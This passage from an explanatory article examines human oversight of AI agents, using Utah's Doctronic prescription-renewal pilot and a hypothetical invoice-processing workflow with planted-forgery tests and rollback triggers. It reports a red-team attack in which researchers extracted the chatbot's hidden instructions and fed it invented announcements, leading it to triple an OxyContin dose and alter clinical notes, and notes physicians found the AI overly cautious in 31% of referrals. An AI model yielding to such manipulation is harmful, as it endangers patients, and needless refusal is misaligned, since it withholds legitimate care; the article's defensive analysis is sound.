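Doctronic's prescription renewal process relies partly on records outside the conversation with the patient. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the patient verifies their identity and photographs the medicine's label. The system then checks Surescripts, a network of prescription records. If Surescripts lists a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and may refer it to a physician.

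In January 2026, the security company Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot. According to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026), the researchers got it to reveal parts of its hidden instructions, including the date when its medical knowledge ended. They then gave it invented announcements from after that date, which led it to triple the standard dose of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller. It also reclassified methamphetamine as an "unrestricted therapeutic", according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026).

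Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, replied that Mindgard had not tested the system used in Utah. He said the Utah system reads patients' medicines from their records, renews only existing prescriptions, and checks doses against outside databases. It can handle only about 190 medicines, and no controlled substances such as OxyContin. Pavelle argued that even if someone tricks a chatbot into writing something unsafe, the chatbot may not be able to prescribe it. Mindgard's founder said his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

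If Pavelle's description is accurate, the most alarming result could not lead to an OxyContin prescription in Utah, because the limit is outside the language model. The test still matters for medicines on the list. SC Media reports that the researchers could also insert false information into a clinical note, which might then go to a clinician for approval. A physician who reads only that note has no independent way to spot the error, so physicians also need to see the pharmacy record.

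Mindgard told Axios that it reported the flaws to Doctronic's support team on January 23 and received an automated message two days later saying the problem was resolved. It wrote again on January 27 to say that the flaws remained, and support closed the ticket again. As at Cline, the warning seems not to have reached anyone who could act on it.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents and concludes that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm "to typical users". That conclusion doesn't cover attackers, who aren't typical users, but the ban on controlled substances applies to everyone.

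### When physicians agree with the AI

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called on the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused because a physician was still approving every prescription renewal before it reached a pharmacy (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The state also kept the power to modify or cancel the pilot.

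The argument depends on how well those physicians review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that they agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months. When a physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved. The definition of agreement can therefore decide whether a system passes. Under a 95% target like Nolla's, a result of 91% would fail and one of 97% would pass. The physicians also work for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

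The agreement rate doesn't measure how often physicians catch wrong renewals. A physician who approved every recommended renewal without reading it would have a 100% agreement rate. Doctronic could learn more by adding some deliberately wrong renewals to the physicians' queue and using software to keep them from reaching a pharmacy. The benchmarks in its draft agreement cover approval, agreement and technical success, but not how often physicians catch errors.

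The pilot has also produced pressure both to loosen and to tighten the AI's limits. Physicians considered the AI overly cautious in 31% of the cases it referred to them instead of renewing, and Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that several medicines, including one for irregular heartbeats, came off the list after safety concerns. It also quotes the American Medical Association's warning that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes."

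### The invoice workflow, rebuilt

Suppose a company receives 2,000 invoices a day, and a proper review takes four minutes. Reviewing all of them would take about 133 hours a day, the work of nearly 17 full-time clerks. One clerk with four hours could either give each invoice about seven seconds or properly review the riskiest 60, which is 3% of the total.

In the new workflow, the agent reads invoices, matches them to orders and prepares payments. Its login can't edit bank details or release money. Ordinary code, rather than the agent, selects the cases for review. The numbers here are invented and add up to 60.

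| Case | Per day | Who decides | Check outside the agent's channel | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or changed bank account | 15 | An accounts clerk | Call a number already on file or found independently | The old details stay and the payment waits |
| No matching order or delivery | 25 | The department that would have ordered it | The warehouse's own delivery record | The payment waits and a deputy is asked the next day |
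| Payment above €10,000 | 10 | A treasury manager | The order and the bank's name check | The payment waits |
| Random choice from the rest | 10 | A second clerk | The original invoice and order | The payment goes ahead and the clerk reviews it later |

New and changed bank accounts deserve the most attention because an outside criminal usually needs the money to reach an account they control. The forged Harlow invoice would therefore go to a clerk even if the amount and order looked normal.

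The random cases protect against mistakes in the selection rules. Without them, the company would learn nothing about the 97% of invoices that nobody reviews, and could miss, for example, a genuine supplier that overcharges slightly each month.

Four hours is probably too low an estimate for this workflow. If each call about a bank account takes 15 minutes, those 15 cases alone need 3.75 hours, and the total rises to 6.75 hours, still about a twentieth of the time needed to review everything. If the company budgets only four hours, the clerk will probably skip the calls, which are the most valuable part of the review.

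An unanswered request should delay the payment, except in the random cases, where the rules have found no reason for concern. Paying an €18,400 invoice three days late costs about €12 at 8% annual interest, so waiting is usually cheap compared with losing the whole amount. If a supplier can't wait, a named deputy can make the decision after the same phone call.

If a physician doesn't answer a prescription renewal request, the patient may be harmed by running out of a drug they need. The request should therefore go to another physician before that happens.

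### Testing the checkpoint

The company can measure the clerks' catch rate by planting false invoices among the real cases. A small team outside the accounts department prepares them, and software blocks their payment whatever the clerk decides. If the clerks catch 80 of 100, the measured rate is 80%, but the Wilson interval used earlier is about 71% to 87%.

| Planted invoices | Caught | Likely range of the true catch rate |
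|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

If clerks catch 80 of 100 planted forgeries, a company that requires a catch rate of at least 70% could accept the result, but one that requires 80% would need more evidence. At two forgeries a day, planting 100 takes 50 working days and adds about eight minutes of daily work, or more if the clerk has to make a call. Planting 20 a day would give a result within a week, but would also teach the clerks to expect forgeries.

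The company should test the selection rules separately, by sending false invoices to the mailbox at the start of the process. If the rules send 90% of them to a person and people catch 80% of those, the workflow stops 72% of the false invoices. Training the clerks won't help catch the 10% they never see. The company should also count how many genuine invoices the clerks refuse.

### Records and the right to refuse

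For each decision, the log should contain the original invoice, the agent's tool calls, the rule that sent the case to a person, and the reviewer's name and answer. It should also record how the reviewer checked the case, such as the phone number they called. The agent must not be able to change any of this. Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, an opinion article about the aerospace and defence industry, recommends also storing an agent's reasoning in a tamper-proof log. That may help an investigator, but it is only the agent's own account, so the log still needs the tool calls.

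A clerk needs the authority to refuse a payment without a manager's permission. Criminals often pose as a director with an urgent request, and a clerk who expects trouble for delaying the payment is easier to fool. If a manager wants to release a refused payment, a second manager should approve it after making the outside check, and the log should record both names. The company also shouldn't judge clerks by how many invoices they clear per hour.

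### Loosening and restoring oversight

The company can begin as Utah did, with a person approving every payment the agent prepares. At 2,000 invoices a day, that is practical only if the agent starts with a small group of suppliers. The company could then end reviews for one type of invoice at a time, such as repeat orders paid to an account that hasn't changed for a year. Before each change, it should require a minimum number of cases, an acceptable result on planted invoices and written approval from someone who doesn't benefit from faster processing.

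People should keep reviewing new and changed supplier bank accounts even after a year without a successful fraud. Perhaps nobody made a serious attempt that year, and one missed fraudulent change can redirect every later payment to that supplier.

Some events should restore full review immediately, without waiting for a meeting:

- A false payment gets through, or a supplier reports a payment that never arrived.
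- The catch rate on planted invoices falls below the agreed minimum.
- The vendor replaces the language model, or the company gives the agent a new tool.
- The agent opens a decoy, such as a fake supplier record that no real task requires. *The Authority Gap* recommends similar traps for detecting hijacked agents.
- Reviewers start answering much faster than the necessary checks allow.

One or two clerks can't review all 2,000 invoices, so restoring full review means paying fewer of them. The company could let the agent keep preparing payments but release only the most urgent ones, each with a person's approval, until it finds the cause. Changing the model calls for the same caution even if nothing has gone wrong, because the earlier results describe how the old model behaved.
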